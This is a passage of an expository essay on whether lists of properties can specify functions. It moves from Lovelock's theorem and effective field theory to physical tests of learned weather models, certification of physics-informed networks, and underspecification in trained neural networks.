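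In four dimensions (three of space and one of time), the only possibilities are the metric g, the Einstein tensor G, which measures curvature, and combinations of the two. The law must therefore have the form

a G + b g = T

where a and b are constants. The strength of gravity determines a, and the accelerating expansion of the universe gives a value for b, which corresponds to Einstein's cosmological constant. The requirements permit a = 0 too, in which case curvature drops out of the equation altogether. Observation has to exclude this trivial solution, just as correct labels had to exclude the constant risk score.

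Not all of the listed assumptions are needed. Lovelock (1972) proved that in four dimensions the result holds without assuming symmetry. *A Unified Approach to Geometric Modifications of Gravity* (2024) adds that it is unnecessary to assume the second derivatives appear only linearly, because this also follows from the other requirements.

The remaining assumptions rule out many alternatives. In five or more dimensions, tensors that combine several copies of the curvature also satisfy the theorem's other conditions, but *n+1 formalism of f(Lovelock) gravity* (2017) explains that these extra contributions vanish in four. *Modified Gravity and Cosmology* (2011) uses the theorem as a guide to rival theories, because each must abandon at least one assumption. Physicists have added fields besides the metric, allowed higher derivatives, and dropped conditions such as zero divergence, and Lovelock's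 theorem does not show that the resulting theories are false.

The limit on derivatives has a physical motive, since equations with more than two time derivatives usually suffer from the Ostrogradsky instability, in which the energy has no lower bound and a system can run away. *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation* (Curiel, 2016) instead requires the tensor to have the same physical units as stress-energy, and proves uniqueness in any number of dimensions without limiting the derivatives. Someone who doubts the limit on derivatives may therefore reach the same law from the assumption about units, but still has to accept some restriction of this kind.

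### Gravity from a massless particle

In *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, Steven Weinberg (1964) derives one of the main principles of general relativity without mentioning curved space. He starts with the S-matrix, which contains a number for each possible outcome of a particle collision, and the square of that number's size is the outcome's probability. He assumes Lorentz invariance, meaning that observers moving at different constant speeds find the same laws. He also assumes that a massless spin-2 particle, the graviton, carries gravity, and that the S-matrix has the mathematical structure physicists expect when particles travel between interactions.

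The argument concerns a collision that also emits a graviton of very low energy:

1. The S-matrix entry contains the graviton's polarisation, which describes the direction of its oscillation. A change of observer can add a multiple of the graviton's momentum q to the polarisation. Observers agree on the result only if the entry becomes zero when q replaces the polarisation.
2. At very low energy, almost all of the emission comes from the particles that enter and leave the collision. Each contributes in proportion to its gravitational coupling f, the strength with which it interacts with gravitons.
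3. When q replaces the polarisation, the condition in the first step becomes an equation: the total of f × p must be the same before and after the collision, where p is a particle's energy and momentum.
4. Energy and momentum are conserved, so the total of p must also be the same before and after.

Suppose particles 1 and 2 collide and particles 3 and 4 emerge. Subtracting f₄ times the conservation equation from the equation in step 3 leaves

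(f₁ − f₄) p₁ + (f₂ − f₄) p₂ = (f₃ − f₄) p₃

Particle 3 can leave at many angles, and for most of them p₃ is not a linear combination of p₁ and p₂. The equation then holds only if all three brackets are zero, so all four particles must have the same coupling.

This result is the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, which is why a hammer and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Einstein assumed this equality, whereas Weinberg derives it. The same reasoning for spin 1 gives the conservation of electric charge. For spin 3 or more, only zero coupling solves the corresponding equation, so such particles cannot produce long-range forces.

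*Matter Couplings and Equivalence Principles for Soft Scalars* (2019) identifies one technical assumption behind the argument, that the interactions among gravitons include general relativity's three-graviton interaction. A universal coupling alone does not give Einstein's full equation, but *Classical General Relativity Derived from Quantum Gravity* (1975) extends the result to show that gravity at long wavelengths must have the structure of Einstein's theory. According to *How higher-spin gravity surpasses the spin two barrier* (2010), the theory of a self-interacting massless spin-2 particle is essentially unique if it contains at most two derivatives. So the argument, like Lovelock's original theorem, depends on a restriction to low energies or few derivatives.

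### Without the limit on derivatives

Physicists usually write a theory as a Lagrangian, a formula from which they derive the equations of motion. For gravity, the simplest choice is the curvature R plus a constant. But R², R³ and countless products with more derivatives are also independent of the coordinates, and they all lead to equations with zero divergence. Symmetry alone therefore permits infinitely many terms, each with its own coefficient.

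Particle physicists have counted the terms for the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and the three forces other than gravity. *The Standard Model effective field theory at work* (Isidori, Wilsch and Wyler, 2023) describes the model as the most general renormalisable theory that its particles and symmetries allow. Renormalisability limits each term to a "dimension" of at most four. A term's dimension is the sum of contributions from its fields and derivatives, so terms with more of them have higher dimensions.

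The limit leaves 19 constants in the usual count: nine particle masses, three force strengths, four numbers for how quarks mix, two for the Higgs field, and one for a possible asymmetry in the strong force. Experiments have measured 18 of them and found that the last is very close to zero.

Without the limit, the Lagrangian becomes a series, which Grzadkowski, Iskrzyński and colleagues (2010), in *Dimension-Six Terms in the Standard Model Lagrangian*, write as

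L = L₄ + (1/Λ) × (dimension-five terms) + (1/Λ²) × (dimension-six terms) + …

where L₄ is the ordinary Standard Model and Λ is the energy at which new physics appears. Each term also has its own coefficient. A theory of this kind, which is meant to work only below some energy, is an effective field theory.

The number of dimension-six terms depends on what one counts. Grzadkowski and colleagues list 59 types, assuming that the terms conserve baryon number, which keeps protons from decaying. Matter comes in three generations, and a type that involves several particles needs a separate coefficient for each combination of generations. *Renormalization Group Evolution of the Standard Model Dimension Six Operators III* (Alonso, Jenkins and colleagues, 2013) counts 2,499 independent real coefficients for three generations. Of these, 1,350 belong to terms that respect CP, the symmetry between matter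 and mirror-image antimatter, and 1,149 to terms that violate it.

Henning, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *2, 84, 30, 993, 560, 15456, 11962, 261485, ...*, confirmed the 2,499 with a general counting method. The title lists the totals for one generation, from dimension 5 to 12. Their formulas also include terms that violate baryon number, which add 546 coefficients at dimension six. The last column below gives a typical size relative to the Standard Model at an energy of Λ/100, if the coefficients are close to 1.

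| Dimension | Coefficients, one generation | Coefficients, three generations | Typical relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 1/100 |
| 6, conserving baryon number | 76 | 2,499 | 1/10,000 |
| 6, violating baryon number | 8 | 546 | 1/10,000 |
| 7 | 30 | 1,542 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 8 | 993 | 44,807 | 1/100,000,000 |

Even listing the terms that the symmetries permit has proved difficult. A 1986 list had 80 baryon-conserving types of term at dimension six. Grzadkowski and colleagues showed that many were redundant and one was missing, leaving 59. Henning and colleagues later found 62 terms at dimension eight that earlier researchers had missed, counting only one generation of fermions.

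### Why the extra terms do little harm

These thousands of coefficients hardly affect most experiments, because each term of dimension six contributes in proportion to (E/Λ)², where E is the energy of the experiment. When E is a hundredth of Λ, this factor is one in ten thousand. A term of dimension eight contributes in proportion to (E/Λ)⁴. A physicist who wants a given accuracy can therefore stop at some dimension and ignore the terms beyond it. Isidori and colleagues explain that such a theory has infinitely many constants but still gives consistent predictions at each order.

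The same reasoning applies to Einstein's equation. The constant in front of an R² term has units of length squared. Even if that length were a millimetre, the term would, by a rough estimate, change gravity near the Earth's surface by one part in 10²⁹, because spacetime is so slightly curved here. Einstein's equation can therefore give accurate predictions for planets even if the limit on derivatives is not an exact law of nature.

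As E approaches Λ, the suppression weakens until all the terms are comparable and the series stops being useful. A small term can also matter when L₄ predicts exactly zero for some quantity. For example, L₄ gives neutrinos no mass, but experiments show that they have some. Grzadkowski and colleagues point out that neither L₄ nor the dimension-six terms can produce these masses, so agreement with observation depends on the dimension-five term.

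The symmetries also don't determine most of the coefficients' values, so experiments have to measure them or set limits on them. *Higgs Effective Field Theories* (2016) reports that researchers usually reduce the 2,499 to a manageable number by making further assumptions, for instance that new physics treats the generations nearly as the Standard Model does. Most analyses at that time used only some of the coefficients.

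### What networks lack

In all the successful cases, the properties hold exactly or with an error that can be estimated. They leave a narrow class of candidates, and a few known values or measurements then select one.

| Candidates | Properties | What remains to be determined |
|---|---|---|
| Positive functions on x > 0 | Bohr and Mollerup's three | Nothing |
| Yes-or-no functions of 20 bits | Linearity | 20 values |
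| Tensors built from the metric and two derivatives | Lovelock's | 2 constants |
| Standard Model terms up to dimension four | Symmetries | 19 constants |
| Baryon-conserving terms of dimension six | Symmetries | 2,499 more constants |
| Yes-or-no functions of 20 warning signs | Monotonicity | At least 184,756 values in the worst case |

The properties in the second and last rows are both exact, and they apply to functions with the same possible inputs and outputs. Linearity narrows down the function much more because it is an equation that relates every input to the 20 known ones, whereas monotonicity is an inequality that doesn't relate two applicants at all if each has a warning sign that the other lacks.

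An equation doesn't determine a function if it connects each input to only a few others. Invariance under quarter turns and reflections, for example, gives at most eight versions of an image the same label. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so even in groups of eight, about 10⁷³⁹⁷ groups have labels that the symmetry doesn't determine.

The random checks also rely on the fact that adding a random bit string to any fixed one gives another random string. Adding two photographs doesn't give a typical photograph, so a program's answers on typical photographs can't be combined in this way to correct its answer on an unusual one.

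Networks have no known counterpart either of the suppression at low energy, which lets a physicist estimate how much the neglected terms might change a prediction. Nobody can make such an estimate for the behaviour that a network's verified properties leave open. The change can be as large as the output allows, as it was for the network that was certified on 10,000 images but called almost every other photograph a frog.

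Linearity testing would work on a network trained to compute a linear function of n bits. But someone who knew that the intended function was linear could write it down from n correct values, without training a network.

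## What can be checked when a network replaces a physical simulation?

Conventional weather models solve equations for moving air, heat and moisture. Most learned weather models contain no such equations. They train on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model, and learn to turn the state of the atmosphere at one time into its state some hours later. Repeating this step produces a forecast. As Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, learned models have outperformed the best conventional forecasts for up to ten days ahead and run up to 100,000 times faster.

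Such a network is difficult to check against the equations because they describe rates of change from moment to moment, whereas the network usually jumps 6 to 24 hours at a time and leaves out many of the small motions that affect those rates. Researchers instead test for properties that a realistic atmosphere should have. Physics-informed networks are easier to check because each represents a smooth solution to a stated equation, and a tester can substitute that solution into the equation.

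### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather, a network developed at the Chinese company Huawei. They added small local disturbances to an average atmosphere x̄. The network N would normally change x̄ as well, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here f is a steady heat source, which the researchers used in only one experiment. The atmosphere stays at x̄ unless they add heat or a disturbance, so any change comes from what they added.

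| Disturbance | Expected response | Pangu-Weather's response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating in the tropics | Winds converge near the heat, and waves spread towards the poles | Both appeared, and the waves grew over 20 days |
| A trough of low pressure over the North Pacific in winter | Storms develop and spread eastwards | A storm formed within two days, and the disturbance reached North America by day 4 |
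| An area of low pressure without any wind | Air flows inwards, then turns until it circles the low | The wind turned in about six hours |
| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it is strong enough and the air is moist | Only lows deeper than about 5 hectopascals intensified, and a strong low decayed in dry air |

In every experiment, the effects of the disturbance spread at a plausible speed. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented this.

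These are metamorphic tests, with the expected relation taken from atmospheric theory. The standard for passing was loose because Hakim and Masanam compared the responses with published results by eye and did not run the same experiments on a conventional model. A response of the right shape but the wrong strength might have passed. They also noticed a fault in Pangu-Weather, whose rates of change jumped whenever a forecast switched between its four separately trained networks, which have steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

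### The missing butterfly effect

Tiny errors in the starting state of a weather simulation grow very quickly inside storm clouds, then spread to larger scales and change the weather worldwide after about two weeks. Smaller errors grow faster at first, so better measurements cannot extend forecasts beyond a certain limit. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the rapid growth of tiny initial differences. They started several runs from almost identical states and measured the variance in the winds between runs. When the initial differences were 0.1% of the uncertainty in today's measurements, a detailed simulation with the conventional model ICON increased this variance about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather showed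 no such rapid growth. Without such growth, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the initial differences were as large as today's uncertainty, Pangu-Weather broadly agreed with ICON.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six learned models for six features of the effect, including rapid early error growth, error growth concentrated where it rains, and a limit to predictability. Even a coarse version of the physical model ICON reproduced all six features at least roughly. None of the learned models did so consistently, and Pangu-Weather and Aurora failed to reproduce any of them.

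GraphCast came closest to matching ICON's early rate of error growth, and its forecasts had a limit of about 15 days, compared with 12 to 13 for ICON. But its errors came from numerical noise, so they were spread evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it rained. In two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the rapid error growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. A tester who measured only the growth rate might have credited these models with physics they lacked.

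The failure had not shown up in forecast scores because ordinary forecasts start with errors about 1,000 times as large as those in the test. Errors of that size grow differently, and the learned models reproduce their growth fairly well. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, although it could matter in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into higher latitudes. But a scientist who used these models to study the limits of predictability would get the wrong answer.

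### Better physics, worse forecasts

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found a stranger failure when they trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. Such predictions should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and small errors grow rapidly when the equations are run backwards. Yet one network had useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

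They trace both failures to training data that leave out small, fast motions. To test this, they trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them accurately but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables, sampled at short intervals, behaved much more like the real system, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

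The four networks in Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. (Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this growth is the true butterfly effect, because ERA5 still leaves out many small motions and some variables, and an hour is far longer than a conventional model's time step. As a separate warning sign, they note that differences at the smallest scales eventually exceeded the physical limit.)

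Rapid error growth is therefore necessary for a faithful simulation of the atmosphere, but not for a good forecast of large-scale weather. Selz and Craig point out that a perfectly trained model that predicts the average outcome should give similar forecasts for nearly identical starting states. Whether the lack of rapid error growth is a fault depends on the model's purpose, just as the right constraint for the pneumonia model depended on its purpose.

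The omitted physics may still matter for forecasts of unusual weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which conventional models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned models, and they ask whether the coarse training data partly explain the difference.

### Energy, mass and balance

Other tests check how a model distributes energy across scales and transfers it between them. On large scales, the atmosphere tends to pass kinetic energy from smaller eddies to larger ones. Chen and colleagues tested four recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts, running each 50 times from a single starting date. AIFS-ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not transfer it as expected. NeuralGCM-ENS, which computes large-scale motion from physical equations, transferred energy correctly but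 had too little of it at scales of a few hundred kilometres. All four models nonetheless produce skilful forecasts.

The usual forecast scores can even reward unphysical behaviour. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, explain that a model which predicts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting another. A blurred forecast with no sharp storm can score better. They propose nine measures to supplement these scores:

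- Three concern the total amounts of dry air, water and energy in the atmosphere.
- Three compare the wind's energy at different scales with that in ERA5.
- Three check relations between quantities, such as wind and pressure.

The total mass of dry air should not change during a ten-day forecast, so the dry-air measure is the only one that can be checked without a reference data set. The amounts of water and energy do change, so the framework compares their trends with those in ERA5. It also has to allow for real imbalances between wind and pressure, for example in storms, because a model that forced them into perfect balance would be unrealistic.

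A program that always predicts that today's weather will continue unchanged would do well on most of the nine measures, just as a constant risk score satisfies monotonicity. It conserves dry air exactly, its winds have realistic energy at every scale, and they match the pressure as well as today's real winds do. But its forecasts would soon be useless, so the measures have to be used alongside forecast scores.

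Developers can also enforce conservation, though most learned weather models don't, partly because ERA5 itself does not strictly conserve mass and energy. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) added corrections to a version of the model FuXi that keep its global budgets of dry air, moisture and energy consistent. According to *WIND* (2026), enforcing all three improves forecasts, particularly of rain, and reduces a tendency to predict drizzle everywhere. But a global correction fixes only the total. If a model adds too much air over Europe, lowering the pressure everywhere by the same percentage restores the total but leaves most of the excess over Europe.

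### Response to warmer oceans

Climate models have to predict conditions outside the historical record. Most learned climate models are trained to reduce forecast errors over a few days (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026), but climate consists of statistics over many years.

Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight learned models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea temperatures. The models did not receive carbon dioxide levels. Because these rise steadily, a network can infer the date from them and memorise when events such as major El Niños occurred.

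The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. They then simulated the same period with every sea-surface temperature raised by 2 or 4 degrees, and their predictions diverged. The correct response to such warming is unknown, but conventional models indicate what is plausible. When models disagree, at least some must be wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

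Testers have a better reference when a network imitates a conventional model instead of the real atmosphere, because they can run the original model under the new conditions. *CAMulator* (2025) describes a network trained to imitate the climate model CAM6. With seas 2 and 4 degrees warmer, the network preserved the main features of the mid-latitude westerly winds, including their shift under warming, but was consistently too cold in the northern winter.

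Another test is to warm one patch of ocean at a time. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, did this with the learned model ACE2-ERA5 and measured the effect on radiation at the top of the atmosphere. The map of sensitive regions agreed with physical understanding. But when they gave the model historical sea temperatures, it did not reproduce the expected downward trend in radiation, so it probably underestimates the response to warming.

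*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests a learned ocean model on conditions from about 6,000 years ago, which are new to the model but within the range of its training data. The model captured regional features of the ocean's temperature response. The paper notes that detailed tests of how such models respond to disturbances are not yet standard practice.

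### Putting a network into its equation

A physics-informed network takes a time t and a position x as inputs and returns an approximate solution v(t, x). Its rates of change follow exactly from its weights, so a computer can calculate how far v is from satisfying the equation. For one version of the Burgers equation, this difference, called the residual, is

r = ∂v/∂t + v ∂v/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²v/∂x²

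The exact solution has a residual r of zero everywhere and matches the given initial and boundary values. Training reduces the network's errors in all three conditions at sampled points. The residual can be used to check the network's answer to the actual problem, unlike the manufactured solutions used to test simulation programs.

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) extends the verification method CROWN to prove bounds on the residual, r, at every time and position in the problem. The resulting tool, ∂-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the network's output and derivatives, combines them into bounds on r, and repeatedly splits the region where the proven bound is furthest from the sampled values. The table shows the largest squared residuals.

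| Equation | Found in 10,000 samples | Found in a million samples | Proven limit | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last row, for the diffusion–sorption equation, shows why sampling is unreliable. This equation describes, for example, how pollutants move through groundwater. The network seemed accurate when sampled at 10,000 points, but sampling at a million points revealed a squared residual almost 20,000 times as large.

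Sampling can miss an important error if it is confined to a tiny region. Suppose a network's residual is 1,000 for a thousandth of a second and zero at all other times. This brief error shifts the solution by about 1. Afterwards the network satisfies the equation exactly, but starting from the wrong value, so a tester who never samples that thousandth of a second finds no fault.

Certifying a single network can take far longer than solving the problem conventionally. Eiras and colleagues report that a conventional solver takes about a minute for the diffusion–sorption equation. The networks were also small, with five to eight hidden layers of 20 to 100 units.

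### From residual to error

A small residual means that v nearly satisfies the equation, but a user wants to know how far v is from the exact solution u. Eiras and colleagues found that the residual and the distance from u tended to rise and fall together for the Burgers equation, but their method does not guarantee that they will. How the two are related depends on whether the equation makes small errors shrink or grow.

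Take the equation u′ = −u, where a quantity decays over time. Suppose the network starts at exactly the right value and its residual r never exceeds ε in size, so v′ = −v + r. Subtracting the exact equation shows that the error d = v − u satisfies

d′ = −d + r, with d(0) = 0

The term −d pulls the error back towards zero. If d reached ε, this pull would be at least as strong as any push from r, so d could not grow further. The exact bound is

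|d(t)| ≤ ε(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

The error therefore stays below ε for as long as the simulation runs.

For u′ = u, the sign changes and the error feeds its own growth:

d′ = d + r, which gives |d(t)| ≤ ε(eᵗ − 1)

A residual that always equals ε reaches this bound. By t = 10, the error can be about 22,000ε, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a residual below about 0.00000045. Any error in the starting value grows by the same factor.

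This error may be acceptable if the solution grows too. If u starts at 1, it also reaches about 22,000 by t = 10, so the error relative to u stays below ε. But if u starts at 0, it stays at 0, and any nonzero output from the network is error. Errors in weather forecasts also grow while temperatures and winds stay within their usual ranges. Even a tiny residual could not guarantee an accurate forecast for a particular day a month ahead, whether it came from a network or a conventional simulation.

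More generally, consider an equation u′ = F(u) in which the slope of F never exceeds μ. The error is then at most

ε(e^(μt) − 1)/μ

or εt if μ is zero. A certified residual and a stability result of this kind together limit the distance to the exact solution at every point. No trivial network can pass such a check. A constant output of 1, for instance, has a residual of 1 for both u′ = u and u′ = −u.

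The resulting bound can still be loose. The certified limit for the Burgers network means that its residual never exceeds about 0.32. For this equation, the average error over the region cannot grow faster than the average size of the residual. The average error at t = 1 is therefore at most about 0.32, ignoring the much smaller errors at the start and the edges, for a solution that varies between −1 and 1. Eiras and colleagues measured an error of about 0.0006.

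*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to bound a network's error at a chosen point. The method first bounds the difference between the network's values and the solution of a discretised equation on a grid. It then adds a bound on the difference between the grid solution and the exact one. A conventional simulation would need this second bound too.

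### Checking the constraints of a power grid

The annual verification competition includes networks that predict generator settings for an electricity grid. Given the demand for power at each location, operators want the cheapest settings that satisfy the laws of electricity and the grid's safety limits. Computing these settings requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, so the network predicts them instead, which is faster.

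Kaulen and colleagues describe four requirements for these predictions:

- The power entering and leaving each junction must balance.
- No transmission line may carry more power than its limits allow.
- Every generator must stay within its permitted output.
- Voltages must stay within their permitted range.

The designers added a component to each network to calculate how badly the predicted settings violate these requirements. They had to build the calculation into the network because it uses sines and cosines, which the competition's query language did not support. A verifier tries to prove that the violation stays below a tolerance for every pattern of demand near a given pattern that has a valid solution.

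This check resembles a residual bound because power balance is an equation, so the verifier can bound how far a prediction departs from it without knowing the correct settings. As with a residual bound, a small violation does not by itself show that a valid setting is close to the predicted one. None of the four requirements concerns cost, so a network could pass while predicting settings that run expensive generators when cheaper ones are available, even though the original optimisation was meant to find the cheapest valid settings.

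## Does adding properties approach a full specification?

A list of properties can replace a full specification only if all the functions that satisfy it agree on the inputs that matter. An engineer could add a fifth requirement, about cost, to the four for the power-grid networks, and keep adding requirements until the list excluded every bad network anyone could think of. Each new property removes some candidates and never brings any back, but the remaining candidates may still disagree on those inputs.

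### Combining properties with a few correct answers

For the lender with five ranked warning signs, 119 rules satisfied both monotonicity and the ranking. Suppose the lender also knows that it should accept an applicant with no signs and refuse one with all five. These two decisions exclude only the rule that accepts everyone and the rule that refuses everyone, so 117 remain.

Other decisions are far more informative. Suppose the lender should refuse an applicant who has only the third and fourth most serious signs, and accept one who has only the most serious and the least serious. Adding signs or replacing them with more serious ones can't turn a refusal into an acceptance, so the refusal extends to everyone with at least two of the four most serious signs, which is 22 of the 32 combinations. By the same reasoning, the acceptance extends to the other ten, so the two decisions leave only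 one possible rule.

The two properties alone left 119 rules, and the two decisions alone would leave 2³⁰, or about a billion. Together, the properties and decisions leave only one. In networks with thousands of inputs, a few decisions rarely determine so many others, because most pairs of inputs are not comparable in this way.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Developers usually check many of a network's answers at once by testing it on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on such a test. They found that these models can behave very differently elsewhere.

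Their simplest example is an epidemic that follows known equations exactly. The equations contain two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.25 with D = 20 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first epidemic peaks with 48% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 5%. A model fitted to early cases will predict one or the other depending on the values from which the fitting started. A doctor who measures how long patients stay infectious can settle the matter, because D then determines β.

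Networks have far more undetermined numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same data 50 times, changing only the random seed, which controls the random choices made during training. The table shows how much the accuracy of the 50 copies varied.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
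| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would cope best with pixelation or blur.

They found the same pattern in language. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are, and all 100 matched people's scores about equally well. Then they tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between a model's preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models were only slightly more likely to rely on gender, so a model can be accurate without relying heavily on it.

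These models are much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But a low test error can still mislead developers, as it did in Hänseroth and Dreßler's 2026 simulation of an overheating sulfur crystal.

### What test accuracy adds

Unlike held-out accuracy, local properties can't be used to estimate how often a network will be right on future inputs from the same source. The network that classified almost every uncertified photograph as a frog had perfect certificates on 10,000 images, but it would fail a held-out test.

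Accuracy also limits how much the surviving models can disagree. If two models are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the inputs, both are right, and therefore agree, on all but e₁ + e₂ of them:

share of inputs on which they disagree ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two models with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of inputs. The ResNet-50 copies were each wrong on about 24% of ordinary photographs, so two of them could have disagreed on up to 48%, but on average they disagreed on 16%. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't limit disagreement on ObjectNet, because its images come from a different source.

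A model with an overall error rate of 5% could also be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the inputs. The pneumonia model had a further problem, because its test data contained the same misleading pattern about asthma as its training data. A constraint that asthma never lowers the predicted risk covers every patient with asthma, however few there are, and doesn't depend on the data.

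Accuracy and properties can therefore each specify some of what the other leaves open, but not all of it. For patients with asthma who are sent home, the constraint gives only the direction of the effect, and the data can't determine its size.

### Do more tests make models more alike?

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models' accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%. Twelve further tests introduced difficulties such as spelling mistakes, negations and misleading word overlap. Scores on these tests were mostly only weakly correlated with each other, except between tests aimed at the same weakness.

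Models that satisfy a long list of properties can still disagree on properties outside it. Suppose each property holds for half of all equally accurate models, independently of the others. Only one model in 1,024 then satisfies ten properties, but half of those models still violate an eleventh, the same fraction as among all the equally accurate models.

In ordinary software, three to six relations often detected planted faults nearly as well as an oracle, probably because the faults were small edits that broke several relations at once. A network's weaknesses seem less closely connected.

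A longer list of properties still helps with the behaviour it covers, and it need not reduce accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues studied models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. The predictions depended partly on the time of day when staff had ordered tests, and the strength of this dependence varied greatly between two models that differed only in their random seed. Hospitals can change their schedules, so developers might want to forbid this dependence. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test set. This result was preliminary, but it makes sense because, if many equally accurate models exist, a constraint can select among them without reducing accuracy.

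### Is the shortage one of language?

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that developers lack adequate languages for writing specifications. Even robustness has to be written down, because it concerns inputs that appear in no data set and so can't be established from data alone. A robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in the competition's original query language.

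The paper also describes an "embedding gap" between the terms in which people understand a problem and the numbers a network receives. For instance, a developer might encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Verifiers work faster if they can treat this input as a continuous range, but they may then report a counterexample at 0.005, which is neither answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* proposes a single language in which a developer states a property once, in the terms of the original problem. Software would translate the property into a training objective and queries for a verifier. People now often write the objective and the queries separately, and researchers have found that the two don't always match.

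Alberti and colleagues take a similar view, and their platform CAISAR already supports some richer statements. For example, a user can pass an altered input through one network, feed the output to a second, and require the second to give a particular label. In another example, the outputs of two networks must differ by at most 0.125 for every permitted input. CAISAR translates such statements for nine existing tools. Version 2.0 of the competition's language has since removed some of the restrictions that both groups criticised.

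One objection is that a better language can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Alberti and colleagues largely concede this for images and text. The other paper explains that a network only needs to behave well on the inputs it will receive, known as the data manifold, but that this set usually has no precise definition. Developers therefore use small regions around the training examples instead. For handwritten digits, these regions contained none of the test images.

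But people also leave out properties they do know, such as the requirement that the collision-avoidance networks treat −180 and 180 degrees alike. A specification language that made developers declare what each input means might have generated that requirement automatically. The case for better languages is therefore strong when inputs have plain meanings, as in aviation and lending, and weaker for photographs.

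Albarghouthi and Bollig doubt that anyone could write down a full specification for recognising a cat or a dog. People agree about most photographs, so the majority verdict of 100 people would be a definite standard, but developers can consult it only one image at a time. This gives them more labelled examples but no formula that a verifier could apply to a whole region of inputs. People also agreed with one another only 81% of the time on the artificial images in Reznik and colleagues' experiment.

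### Reasons for trust without a full specification

Philosophers have asked what could justify relying on a network that nobody can fully specify or understand. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable system, meaning one that would usually give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. Nobody has to understand the system's inner workings, because Durán judges reliability by indicators such as low error rates, formal verification, the use of expert knowledge and established theory, and criticism from other scientists.

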